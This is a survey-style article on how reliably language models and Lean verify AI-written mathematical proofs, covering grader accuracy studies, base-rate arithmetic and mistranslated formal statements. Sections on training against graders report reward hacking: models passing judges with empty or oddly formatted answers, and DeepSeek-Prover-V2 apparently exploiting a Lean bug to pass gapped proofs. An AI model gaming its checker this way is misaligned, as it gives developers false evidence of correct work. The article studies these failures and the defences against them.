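Contest problems also avoid the difficulty of research's dependence on earlier papers, as ByteDance's later paper *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) acknowledges. They are designed to require no knowledge of particular research papers, while a research proof may combine results from many. Someone may have to formalize those papers before Lean can check the proof. Most Olympiad algebra and number theory uses ideas that Mathlib already contains, though Myers noted in 2025 that some geometry problems still required workarounds for missing definitions.

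A project called First Proof tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research. In its second round, in 2026, at least one system gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of the ten problems, according to Scientific American. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to that round's stricter rules.

Contest results were also a poor guide to how soon AI would contribute to research. In a July 2025 post that Willison quotes, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether the gold medals showed that AI would soon prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Sixteen months later, Alpöge published the proof he had found with Claude's help.

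## How often do language-model graders misjudge a proof?

Researchers measure a model grader's accuracy by giving it proofs that experts have already marked and comparing the verdicts. Published results range from barely better than guessing to about as accurate as a human grader. Much of the spread comes from differences between models and between tasks. For example, judging a proof right or wrong is easier than giving it a mark out of 7.

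### Graders up to 2025

Language-model graders first succeeded on simple exercises. In *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024), the best models trained on graded induction proofs were slightly more accurate than human graders. They still missed some elementary errors, such as starting the induction at n = 1 instead of n = 0.

General-purpose models were much less reliable on harder proofs. Shao and colleagues found that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws as valid.

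*The Open Proof Corpus* shows how quickly model graders improved. Thirteen judges, who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as right or wrong. The researchers then tested model graders on 292 of these proofs, of which 36% were right. GPT-4.1 graded 61.4% of them correctly, less than the 64% it would have got by rejecting every proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 85.4% correctly, and GPT-5 did best with 89.3%. On 560 proofs of undergraduate problems from the Putnam, however, GPT-5 scored 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 70.9%.

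*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) sets a harder task. Its IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs that experts marked from 0 to 7 at Google DeepMind's request. A grader sees only the problem and the proof, and must sort the proof into one of four roughly equal groups: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 54.0%, and the Gemini model that won gold at the 2025 IMO scored 50.2%. All mistakes count equally, although some matter less than others. Calling an almost correct proof correct lowers a grader's score as much as calling an incorrect one correct.

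The same paper also reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reference solution and marking guidelines, its scores correlated highly with the experts' scores, at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But these correlations compare each prover's average over 30 problems, so an undeserved 7 on one problem can cancel out an undeserved 0 on another. A grader that gave every prover two points too many could also have a perfect correlation. On 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems fell to 0.87. A grader like this can rank provers fairly well and still be unreliable on individual proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) warns that it can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, and reports experts' marks for some of its own results as a check.

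### The best graders in 2026

By 2026, at least one model could mark Olympiad proofs almost exactly as people did. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena project had three models mark AI-written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and people then reviewed all the solutions. The table shows the percentage of available points each prover received.

| Author of the proofs | After human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks | Claude Opus 4.6's marks | GPT-5.4's marks |
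|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

As a grader, GPT-5.4 came within 0.6 percentage points of the final totals. The other two graders were too generous, especially to the weakest prover. All three looked accurate on GPT-5.4's proofs, because even a lenient grader makes few mistakes when nearly every proof is correct.

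This comparison may make GPT-5.4 look better than it was. The reviewers started from the models' marks, so they may have overlooked mistakes that all three models missed. The contest also had only six problems.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results for current graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They inserted errors into model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, choosing each error to lower the mark by a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large differences in marks more than small ones. The two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. Models given a reference solution and the marking scheme all had kappas below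 0.70, and without them the best model reached 0.53.

Several models were also far too lenient. Even with the reference and the scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many out of 7 on average, and Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, gave more than 2 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by about 0.6 points.

These results don't necessarily conflict with MathArena's. A planted error in an otherwise polished solution could be harder to spot than the mistakes a prover makes when it can't solve the problem. Also, GPT-5.4 is not among the four graders that Ospanov and colleagues compare in most detail. It seems likely that the best graders now come close to human marks on ordinary Olympiad proofs, while many widely used models still give marks that are too high.

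The evidence is thinner for more advanced mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers advanced undergraduate and early graduate material, reports that standard methods of model grading "correlate poorly with expert judgment". *LemmaBench* (2026) used three models to judge proofs of lemmas from research papers and found that their verdicts could differ. Experts reviewed only 44 of those proofs, too few to measure a grader's error rates precisely.

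### How reliable are the human graders?

All of these studies treat experts' marks as the truth, but experts make mistakes too. The organizers of *The Open Proof Corpus* had a second judge mark about 10% of the proofs, and the two judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904$$

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5, whose verdicts agreed with the judges' 89.3% of the time. If the judges are wrong 5% of the time, GPT-5's own error rate q satisfies 0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.893, so q is about 6%. On this estimate, GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as one of the judges.

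The calculation assumes that graders make mistakes independently. But a subtle error is easy for everyone to miss, and two graders who miss the same error will agree, so the true error rates could be higher than 5% and 6%. Most disagreements between the judges arose because one of them had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions couldn't have prevented that.

After the first several hundred proofs, the judges could also see a summary from OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible problems but gave no verdict. They said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have steered them towards o4-mini's opinions, but their rate of agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly.

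People disagree more when they have to give marks. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs, and marks within one point of each other to 85%. Luong and colleagues point out that most solutions at real Olympiads get either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, and that graders are usually consistent. The planted errors produced more proofs in the middle of the scale, where it is harder for graders to agree.

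Research-level proofs are also hard to grade because a competent mathematician may not know the results they cite. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently graded answers to 43 research-level questions, giving 144 pairs of verdicts to compare. The organizers found that when two verdicts disagreed, the second expert had sometimes failed an answer because they didn't know that a cited theorem existed and applied. The organizers expect fewer such false rejections from their main graders, who know the subject of their own questions better. A model trained on more papers than an expert has read might also avoid some of these errors, but it would have to distinguish real citations from invented ones.

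The First Proof challenge also relied on experts' judgment. Experts can call a proof essentially correct even if it has gaps, so the number of problems counted as solved depends partly on how much repair a judge will allow.

Knowing that an AI system wrote a proof might also affect a person's verdict. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the organizers of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest, a Hungarian competition for university students, agreed to mark a set of AI-written solutions without telling their jury its source. The Putnam's graders knew that they were marking a model's work.

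### When most of the proofs are wrong

As an earlier example showed, a pass from the same grader is worth much less when few of the submitted proofs are right. In general, if a fraction b of the submitted proofs are right, and a grader passes a fraction T of the right ones and F of the wrong ones, then the share of passed proofs that are right is

$$\frac{bT}{bT+(1-b)F}$$

A grader that passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones is about 90% accurate on any mixture of the two. If half of 1,000 proofs are correct, it passes 450 correct proofs and 50 incorrect ones, so 90% of the proofs it passes are correct. If only 5% are correct, as might happen with a prover working on very hard problems, it passes 45 correct proofs and 95 incorrect ones, so only about 32% of the proofs it passes are correct.

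A person would face the same problem. Given 50 right proofs and 950 wrong ones, a person who misjudges 5% of each would pass, on average, 47.5 right proofs and 47.5 wrong ones, so only half of the passed proofs would be right. For 90% of the passed proofs to be right, a grader that passes 90% of right proofs could pass only about 0.5% of wrong ones. No study described here comes close to showing that a model or a single person can do this.

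If a second grader had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently of the first, it would pass on average 40.5 of the 45 correct proofs and 9.5 of the 95 incorrect ones. This would raise the share of correct proofs among those passed from 32% to 81%. But if it missed all the same errors as the first grader, it would pass all 95 incorrect proofs.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between passing wrong proofs and rejecting right ones, so it isn't enough to predict how likely a passed proof is to be right. The tests by Moshkov and colleagues at Nvidia, described earlier, are unusual in measuring the two errors separately. If only 5% of proofs were right, about 11% of the proofs their original model passed would be right, compared with 14% for the stricter version they trained. The stricter model accepted far fewer wrong proofs, but it also rejected so many right ones that its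 passes were only slightly more reliable.

These calculations also assume that error rates stay the same as proofs get harder. GPT-5's lower accuracy on undergraduate proofs suggests that they rise, and they could rise further once a prover has trained against the grader.

### Typical mistakes

One common mistake is to accept a false step because the argument around it looks competent. Luong and colleagues give an example from an inequality problem about four numbers. The proof had established that a quantity A was at least B and that 2A was at least C. It then claimed that 2B must be at least C. This doesn't follow. If A is 10, B is 3 and C is 18, both established facts are true, but 2B is only 6. The grader accepted the step even though it had a reference solution to compare with.

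An unproved lemma can be even harder to catch, because every statement in the proof may be true. The grader has to notice that an argument is missing and decide whether a reader could easily supply it. Experts disagree about how much a proof may leave out. One of the marking schemes in *QEDBENCH* lets a proof omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for models that check proofs step by step, is much stricter and counts a step as wrong if it depends on any earlier mistake. A grader that follows one standard will seem inaccurate to researchers who apply the other, so some reported errors are differences of opinion about rigour.

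Language-model graders also reject unusual arguments that are mostly or entirely right. In another example from Luong and colleagues, a prover solved a geometry problem by a method that the reference solution and the guidelines hadn't anticipated. The main lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition, that a certain line segment has a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove, and the rest of the solution worked. A human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, but the model grader marked all of it wrong. Lean would also have rejected the lemma as stated.

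It is less clear whether models favour their own proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested four models as both provers and graders, and three graded their own proofs least accurately. For example, o3 reached the right verdict on only 76.9% of its own proofs. The researchers think models have trouble recognizing their own mistakes. That would fit the result, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a grader was too lenient or too harsh.

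The 2026 evidence points more to general leniency than to models favoring their own proofs. In MathArena's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated its own proofs by 11 percentage points and Claude's by 19. Claude overrated its own proofs by about 12 points, and GPT-5.4 hardly overrated its own at all. In *LemmaBench*, GPT-5.5 judged its own proofs more harshly than the other two judges did. Shared blind spots are still a risk when a model grades its own work.

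Models also tend to accept a false premise. For a test called BrokenArXiv, MathArena took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers, changed each one to make it false, and asked models to prove it. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or said that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. The model that marked Olympiad proofs most accurately still claimed to prove most of the false statements it was given.

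BrokenArXiv tests provers rather than graders. Still, a grader that takes a theorem's truth for granted may also assume that a flawed proof of it must work somehow. Olympiad tests would rarely reveal this weakness, because the statements contestants have to prove are true.

### Which remedies work?

*The Open Proof Corpus* found no statistically significant change in graders' accuracy when they were given a correct solution alongside the proof. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for o3, but fell by 0.3 for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem, and the grader still has to find the error in a different attempt.

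Marking schemes seem more useful when the grader has to award partial credit. In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, a reference solution and a marking scheme together raised the average kappa by 0.06, or about 24%. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and invented things.

Taking a majority vote over several readings improves grading slightly. With five readings, GPT-5's accuracy in the Open Proof Corpus test rose from 89.3% to 90.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 88.1%. Ospanov and colleagues used sixteen readings and found that voting raised the average kappa by about 5% compared with a single reading. Their setting made each model's answers vary little, which left less for the vote to correct.

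Voting can even make grading worse, because it reinforces whichever verdict is more common. Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of finding the fault in a wrong proof and a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a correct one. The table shows the results of different rules, assuming the readings are independent. In the last row, a second check confirms 90% of real faults and 20% of invented ones.

| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
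|---|---|---|
| One reading | 60% | 5% |
| Majority of five readings | 68% | 0.1% |
| Reject if any of five readings reports a fault | 8% | 23% |
| Reject if any reported fault is confirmed | 11% | 5% |

A majority vote across several readings accepts more wrong proofs than a single reading does, because most readings miss the fault. Rejecting a proof if any reading objects catches nearly all of the wrong proofs, but it also rejects almost a quarter of the right ones because of invented faults. Confirming objections before rejecting a proof keeps most of that improvement in catching wrong proofs and avoids most of the false rejections. DeepSeek labels new proofs in roughly this way, but Nvidia's competition rule did not include a step to confirm objections.

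The figures in the table are invented. Real readings by the same model aren't independent, so the strict rules would probably catch fewer wrong proofs than the table suggests.

Ospanov and colleagues instead had a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the marks were, focusing more on the most promising ones. With sixteen rounds of judging, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63, from a best of 0.46 with majority voting, and cut its average overmarking from 1.3 points to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't improve on its best kappa of 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet judge proofs of open problems.

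Models can also compare two proofs instead of scoring each one. For each hard competition problem in an experiment with *The Open Proof Corpus*, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and then chose one to submit. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by individual verdicts or scores raised this to about 36%, and choosing through a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. Comparisons are a good way to choose which proof to submit or develop further. But a tournament always has a winner, even if all eight proofs are wrong, so someone still has to check the winning proof.

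## What happens to each signal when a model is trained against it?

A test of a grader measures its error rates on one collection of proofs. When a system uses the grader to select proofs or train a prover, the system's proofs shift towards ones that the grader wrongly accepts.

Selection does this even without any training. Suppose that each wrong proof has a 2% chance of passing, and that a prover makes 100 independent attempts at a problem, all of them wrong. The chance that at least one passes is

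$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

The grader catches 98% of wrong proofs, but a system that submits whatever passes would still usually submit a wrong one. Lowering the share it misses from 2% to 0.1% helps, but with 1,000 independent wrong attempts, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one passes. Real attempts aren't independent, because a prover tends to repeat its mistakes, so the share of its wrong proofs that pass will range from none on some problems to most on others.

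Training adds to the problem because the prover learns to write more of whatever passed. Suppose a prover works on very hard problems and learns by imitating the proofs that pass, so that each round of proofs has the same mix as those that passed in the previous round. At first, 0.1% of its proofs are right, and the grader passes 90% of those. Another 1% use a trick, such as citing a nonexistent theorem, that gets past the grader 95% of the time. The rest are ordinary wrong proofs, and the grader passes 2% of them.

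| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proofs | 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| Wrong proofs that use the trick | 1.0% | 31.5% | 88.2% |
| Other wrong proofs | 98.9% | 65.5% | 3.9% |
| Share of all wrong proofs that pass | 2.9% | 32% | 91% |

The grader stays the same throughout. At the start it catches 97% of wrong proofs, which would look excellent in a test. Two rounds later it passes 91% of them, because nearly all the wrong proofs now use the trick. A developer who watched only the overall pass rate would see it rise from 3% to 91% and might think training had gone very well.

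### Experiments with model graders

Real training can go wrong in the same way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was a correctness score from 1 to 5, given by another small model that saw the problem, the true answer and the response.

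The judge's score rose sharply, while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to get undeserved high scores by using odd formatting. The table gives the final percentage of correct answers for models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. It also shows the results when a simple program, rather than the judge, compared the answers.

| Training | 0.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, program | 1.5B, judge |
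|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Penalty for steep gradients | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. The smaller model still improved, but only about a third as much as it did with the program.

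The first penalty, a common safeguard, keeps the model close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues propose the second, which steers training away from places where a small change in the model's parameters changes the reward sharply. They argue that exploits often depend on narrow quirks of the judge, which produce these sharp changes. The second penalty worked best, but it still left the larger model about 8 percentage points below its score with the program. They also warn that it could favour a mistake that the judge makes consistently. A proof grader that accepts almost any confident citation might have such a weakness.

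A more accurate judge isn't necessarily safer to train against. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges, again on problems with known answers. The six judges whose accuracy they measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but several of them also accepted responses with no mathematics, such as a bare claim that the answer was correct.

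Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which of these flaws the model would exploit first. They calculated each flaw's exposure,

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot p\cdot f$$

where N is the number of responses in each training step, p is how often the starting model produces a certain kind of empty response, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a kind that makes up 1% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A kind that makes up 4% of responses and passes only 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so the model should exploit it first.

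The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it exploited the flaw with the highest exposure first, as predicted. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

All 12 runs used hard problems. Under GRPO, a response gets more credit when the other responses in its group fail, so an accepted trick was worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. This matters for provers because developers want to train them on problems at the edge of their ability.

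Choosing between two of the study's judges by accuracy would have selected the worse reward. One was a version of the other with further training as a checker. It was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. It also accepted one nearly empty response on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

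The study gives less evidence of how often a model would find such flaws unaided. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses were of the kinds that Lyu and colleagues tracked, so they added examples of such responses to the model's earlier training. In three control runs without those examples, the model exploited no flaws in 300 steps. In later runs, the added examples made up less than 4% of the earlier training, and exposure still predicted the first exploit all six times.

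The judges in both studies only had to compare the model's answer with a given correct answer, not grade a proof. Grading a proof is harder and leaves more room for mistakes. But a strong proof grader would probably reject an empty response, so a prover would need a subtler exploit.

### Evidence from training on proofs

The direct evidence from proof training is more encouraging. Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano against a fixed grader, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Both the reward and the prover's scores on two separate sets of proof problems rose during training. If QED-Nano had learned only to raise its reward through strange formatting, those scores should have fallen, as scores did on GSM8K.

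Several features of the training may have helped. The grader was five times the size of the prover and had a marking scheme for each problem. To save computing time, Qu and colleagues also removed problems on which every attempt by the original model failed. This excluded problems on which only proofs that fooled the grader would have scored well.

Rising scores can't rule out a milder form of reward hacking, in which the prover gets better at mathematics and also better at hiding gaps. Another DeepSeek model gave DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs higher marks than human experts did, which is some reason to worry about this. But the difference could be ordinary leniency, which many graders show towards provers that never trained against them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare the grader's marks with experts' marks before and after training.

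Rewarding individual steps may carry a greater risk. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of models trained to score reasoning, that models that score each step may suffer "severe reward hacking" because their scores are noisier. They also conclude that a scoring model's accuracy in tests may not reflect its usefulness in training, which is consistent with what Lyu and colleagues found.

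### How a prover profited from a flaw in Lean

Lean's verdict can also fail as a reward. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2. DeepSeek said that the prover had solved 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, a large improvement on earlier provers, but within a day Wang Jingting pointed out that the two sample proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing of substance. In Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, other users then worked out what had happened.

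The old version of Lean that DeepSeek used could fail to warn about a gap in a proof. When a certain combination of commands caused this, the kernel never accepted the theorem, and Lean never added it to its records. DeepSeek's previous prover used Lean's messages to judge whether a proof was correct, and the new one apparently did the same, so its checking program treated the missing warning as a pass.

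The users couldn't see the training, but they found good circumstantial evidence that the prover had learned the exploit during it. The previous prover hadn't used the command that left the gap. DeepSeek's paper also described an unusual technique as a skill that the smaller of its two models had discovered through reinforcement learning, and that model used it often. Thomas Zhu at first thought the technique's link with the bug was a coincidence, but after more tests he concluded that the technique was a way to trigger the bug. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the exploit could explain why the model with 7 billion parameters sometimes beat the one with 671 billion.

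The known damage was small. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three invalid proofs, two for Putnam problems and one for miniF2F. Users re-checked all 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released and found only that one invalid proof. It wasn't in the part of miniF2F used for the headline score of 88.9%, so the score didn't change.

Rute was surprised that the prover hadn't used the trick more, since the trick could apparently "prove" almost anything. Perhaps the prover rarely wrote the right combination of commands, though the checking program may have accepted the trick nearly every time. Another user guessed that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model for long enough. If so, the small number of bad proofs was partly luck.

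Newer versions of Lean report the gap. *Prover Agent* (2025) notes that DeepSeek revised its paper to give results with the bug fixed. Forum users' tests found the bug only in Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) says it lasted until 4.20.0. The discrepancy may come from a second bug that Zhu found during the investigation, which could make a newer version of Lean omit a gap from its list of axioms.

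Rute also pointed out that lean4checker alone would have missed the bad proofs. It re-checks only theorems that Lean has recorded, and Lean hadn't recorded these. SafeVerify caught the miniF2F proof because it looks for the expected theorem, which was missing. A training program should therefore confirm that the kernel accepted the right theorem, not just that no check reported an error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends putting the strictest available checks into the reward itself. This slows training, but an exploit found afterwards can waste the whole run.

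Even with a perfect proof checker, a model can exploit theorems that people have stated incorrectly in Lean. In a discussion with Rute, Zhu suggested that the prover had also learned to do this.

### Repairing Lean and repairing a grader

Once someone has found a flaw in Lean, the developers can usually patch it, and anyone can find out which old proofs relied on it. One user found the only suspicious DeepSeek proof by searching the text of the released files. *ProofGate* later audited all 635 released miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, checking each proof with the version of Mathlib its prover had used.

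Keeping the original version of Lean and adding stricter checks is safer than moving proofs to a newer version. When a forum user moved the DeepSeek proofs to a newer version, Lean rejected 73 of them, mostly because theorems had new names or commands behaved differently. Those rejections are very weak evidence that the mathematics is wrong.

Patching Lean doesn't change the prover, however. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran the smaller DeepSeek model with the old version of Lean more than a year later and found that it still exploited the flaw. A check of the axioms caught the bad proofs. The prover will keep producing such proofs until someone trains it not to, but an up-to-date checker will reject them.

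More bugs will also turn up. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a bug to make Lean appear to accept a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real formalization runs to 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next version.

An undiscovered flaw in Lean could do more harm in training than a typical grader's mistake, because it might let the prover "prove" every statement it is given. But an exploit that powerful is also easier to notice. A prover like AlphaProof, which tries both to prove and to disprove its training statements, might produce a proof and a disproof of the same statement. Since they can't both be valid, developers would know that something had gone wrong without reading either one. A grader's mistakes usually have smaller effects, so a prover could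 benefit from them for a long time before anyone noticed.

Repairing a grader is also much less precise. Developers can collect examples of the mistake and train the grader to reject them, but this changes its parameters and may change its verdicts on unrelated proofs. They can compare the old and new graders on earlier proofs, but an expert has to settle each disagreement, and both graders may be wrong even where they agree.

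Blocking one exploit with a fixed rule is more predictable, but it may only lead the prover to another exploit. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their runs with the prover's first exploit blocked. In both, the prover found a different one, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

### Can the grader keep up?

These experiments kept the judge fixed, but a developer can keep improving it, as DeepSeek did by training its grader on the prover's latest proofs. If the grader learns to detect each new trick soon after the prover starts using it, each trick will raise the prover's scores only briefly.

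Some judges resist the known tricks far better than others, and building a judge for the task can evidently matter more than making it bigger. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty response on xVerify, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters built for checking answers. It accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model trained against it never exploited it. A general-purpose judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems.

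But Lyu and colleagues could test these judges only because earlier researchers had listed the tricks and a simple program could identify the correct answers. A developer training a prover on new mathematics has no such list and needs experts to identify the correct proofs. The judge that became easier to exploit after further training also shows that improving a grader's accuracy can create new weaknesses.

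DeepSeek's automatic labeling also can't correct a mistake that the grader never detects. Experts confirmed most of DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs, so its training didn't collapse. But QED-Nano also improved, and its grader never changed, so we can't credit DeepSeek's success to retraining the grader without an experiment that compares a retrained grader with a fixed one on the same prover.

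Developers could look for wrong proofs that pass by regularly having experts check a random sample of newly passed proofs. In the imaginary example at the start of this section, the pass rate rises from 3% to 91% over two rounds, while the share of passed proofs that are right rises from about 3% to about 8%. Experts who read 100 passed proofs from the final round would find about 92 wrong ones, most of them using the same trick.

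## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so if a translator has accidentally changed the problem, even a flawless kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### How a translation goes wrong

Ordinary arithmetic causes some of the easiest mistakes. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, and natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0. It accepts both of these lines:

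```lean
example : (0 - 1 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
example : ∃ a b : Nat, a - b + b ≠ a := ⟨0, 1, by decide⟩
```

The second line states that a − b + b = a fails for some natural numbers. Its proof uses a = 0 and b = 1. Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, so 0 − 1 + 1 is 1. An equation can fail this way even when both sides are natural numbers in ordinary arithmetic. For example, the schoolbook identity (n − 1)² = n² − 2n + 1 fails at n = 1, where the left side is 0 but Lean evaluates the right side, 1 − 2 + 1, as 0 + 1 = 1.

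Division has similar conventions. Any number divided by zero is 0, so the true claim that no number has 0 as its reciprocal becomes false. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 equals 0. A translator who writes a square root as x^(1/2), without specifying that the exponent is a real number, can end up with x⁰, which is always 1.

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, and they save work. Authors can write a fraction without first proving that its denominator isn't zero, and Mathlib's theorems include the extra conditions where they are needed. For example, its version of a − b + b = a requires b ≤ a. But a translator thinking in ordinary arithmetic may leave such a condition out.

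One of the AlphaProof proofs that Hubert and colleagues published depends on Lean's convention that an infinite sum equals 0 if it doesn't converge. In the problem, from the 2000 Putnam, an infinite list of positive numbers adds up to A, where A is greater than 0, and the task is to find what values the sum of their squares can take. AlphaProof used the convention to show that the original sum converges, since otherwise A would be 0.

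The convention does no harm there, but it would if a translator had also allowed A = 0. No list of positive numbers adds up to 0, so the problem should then have no possible answers. But Lean gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … the value 0 because it doesn't converge, so the list qualifies, and the sum of its squares, π²/6, would count as a possible answer.

A mistranslated theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every strictly decreasing sequence of positive numbers converges, and the translator makes the terms natural numbers. No infinite sequence of natural numbers is strictly decreasing, so no claim about all such sequences can have a counterexample. Lean will accept a proof that they all converge, and also a proof that they all converge to 7.

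### How many statements are wrong?

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the formal and informal versions of the problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, and found discrepancies in more than half. Some formal statements were wrong, and others made the problem easier.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole task an AI contestant would face, which is to read a problem in prose, translate it into Lean and prove the translation. A system got credit only if its theorem matched the original problem. The best combination of existing models succeeded on about 36% of the problems. Earlier work had reported accuracies of 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which multiplied together would suggest about 67%. After they corrected the benchmark, the best result rose to 70%.

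Translation gets harder beyond school mathematics. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues reported in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025) that the best methods they tested translated at most 45.1% of undergraduate statements correctly. AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60% of a set of past IMO problems in 2024. Newer models probably do better, but these tests did not measure their error rates.

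Mistranslations can make up a much larger share of the statements a system proves than of those it attempts. For example, a system might attempt 1,000 formal translations of open problems, of which 950 are correct. It might prove 0.5% of the correct ones, because open problems are hard, but 20% of the wrong ones, because a mistake often makes a problem easy. It would prove about 5 correct translations and 10 wrong ones, so about two thirds of its apparent successes would be mistranslations.

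### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle a Lean statement of problem 124 from a website that lists Erdős's problems. The statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of conjectures in Lean that Google DeepMind started. Aristotle returned a complete proof. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, announced that it had settled a question open since a 1996 paper. The proof was correct, but it solved an easier version of the problem than the one in that paper.

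The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, d_r, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each number has a list of powers, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on for 3. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The harder version leaves out the 1s, and possibly more of the smallest powers, and requires that the starting numbers have no common factor.

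With the 1s included, there is a short proof. Merge the lists in order of size, which gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … in the example. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries if the first entry is 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. To check this for an entry N, let dᵢ^eᵢ be the smallest power of dᵢ that hasn't appeared yet. It is at least N, so the entries before N add up to

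$$\sum_i \frac{d_i^{e_i}-1}{d_i-1}\ \ge\ (N-1)\sum_i\frac{1}{d_i-1}\ \ge\ N-1$$

as Brown's criterion requires. Leaving out the 1s lowers the total by 1 for each list, and the argument no longer works.

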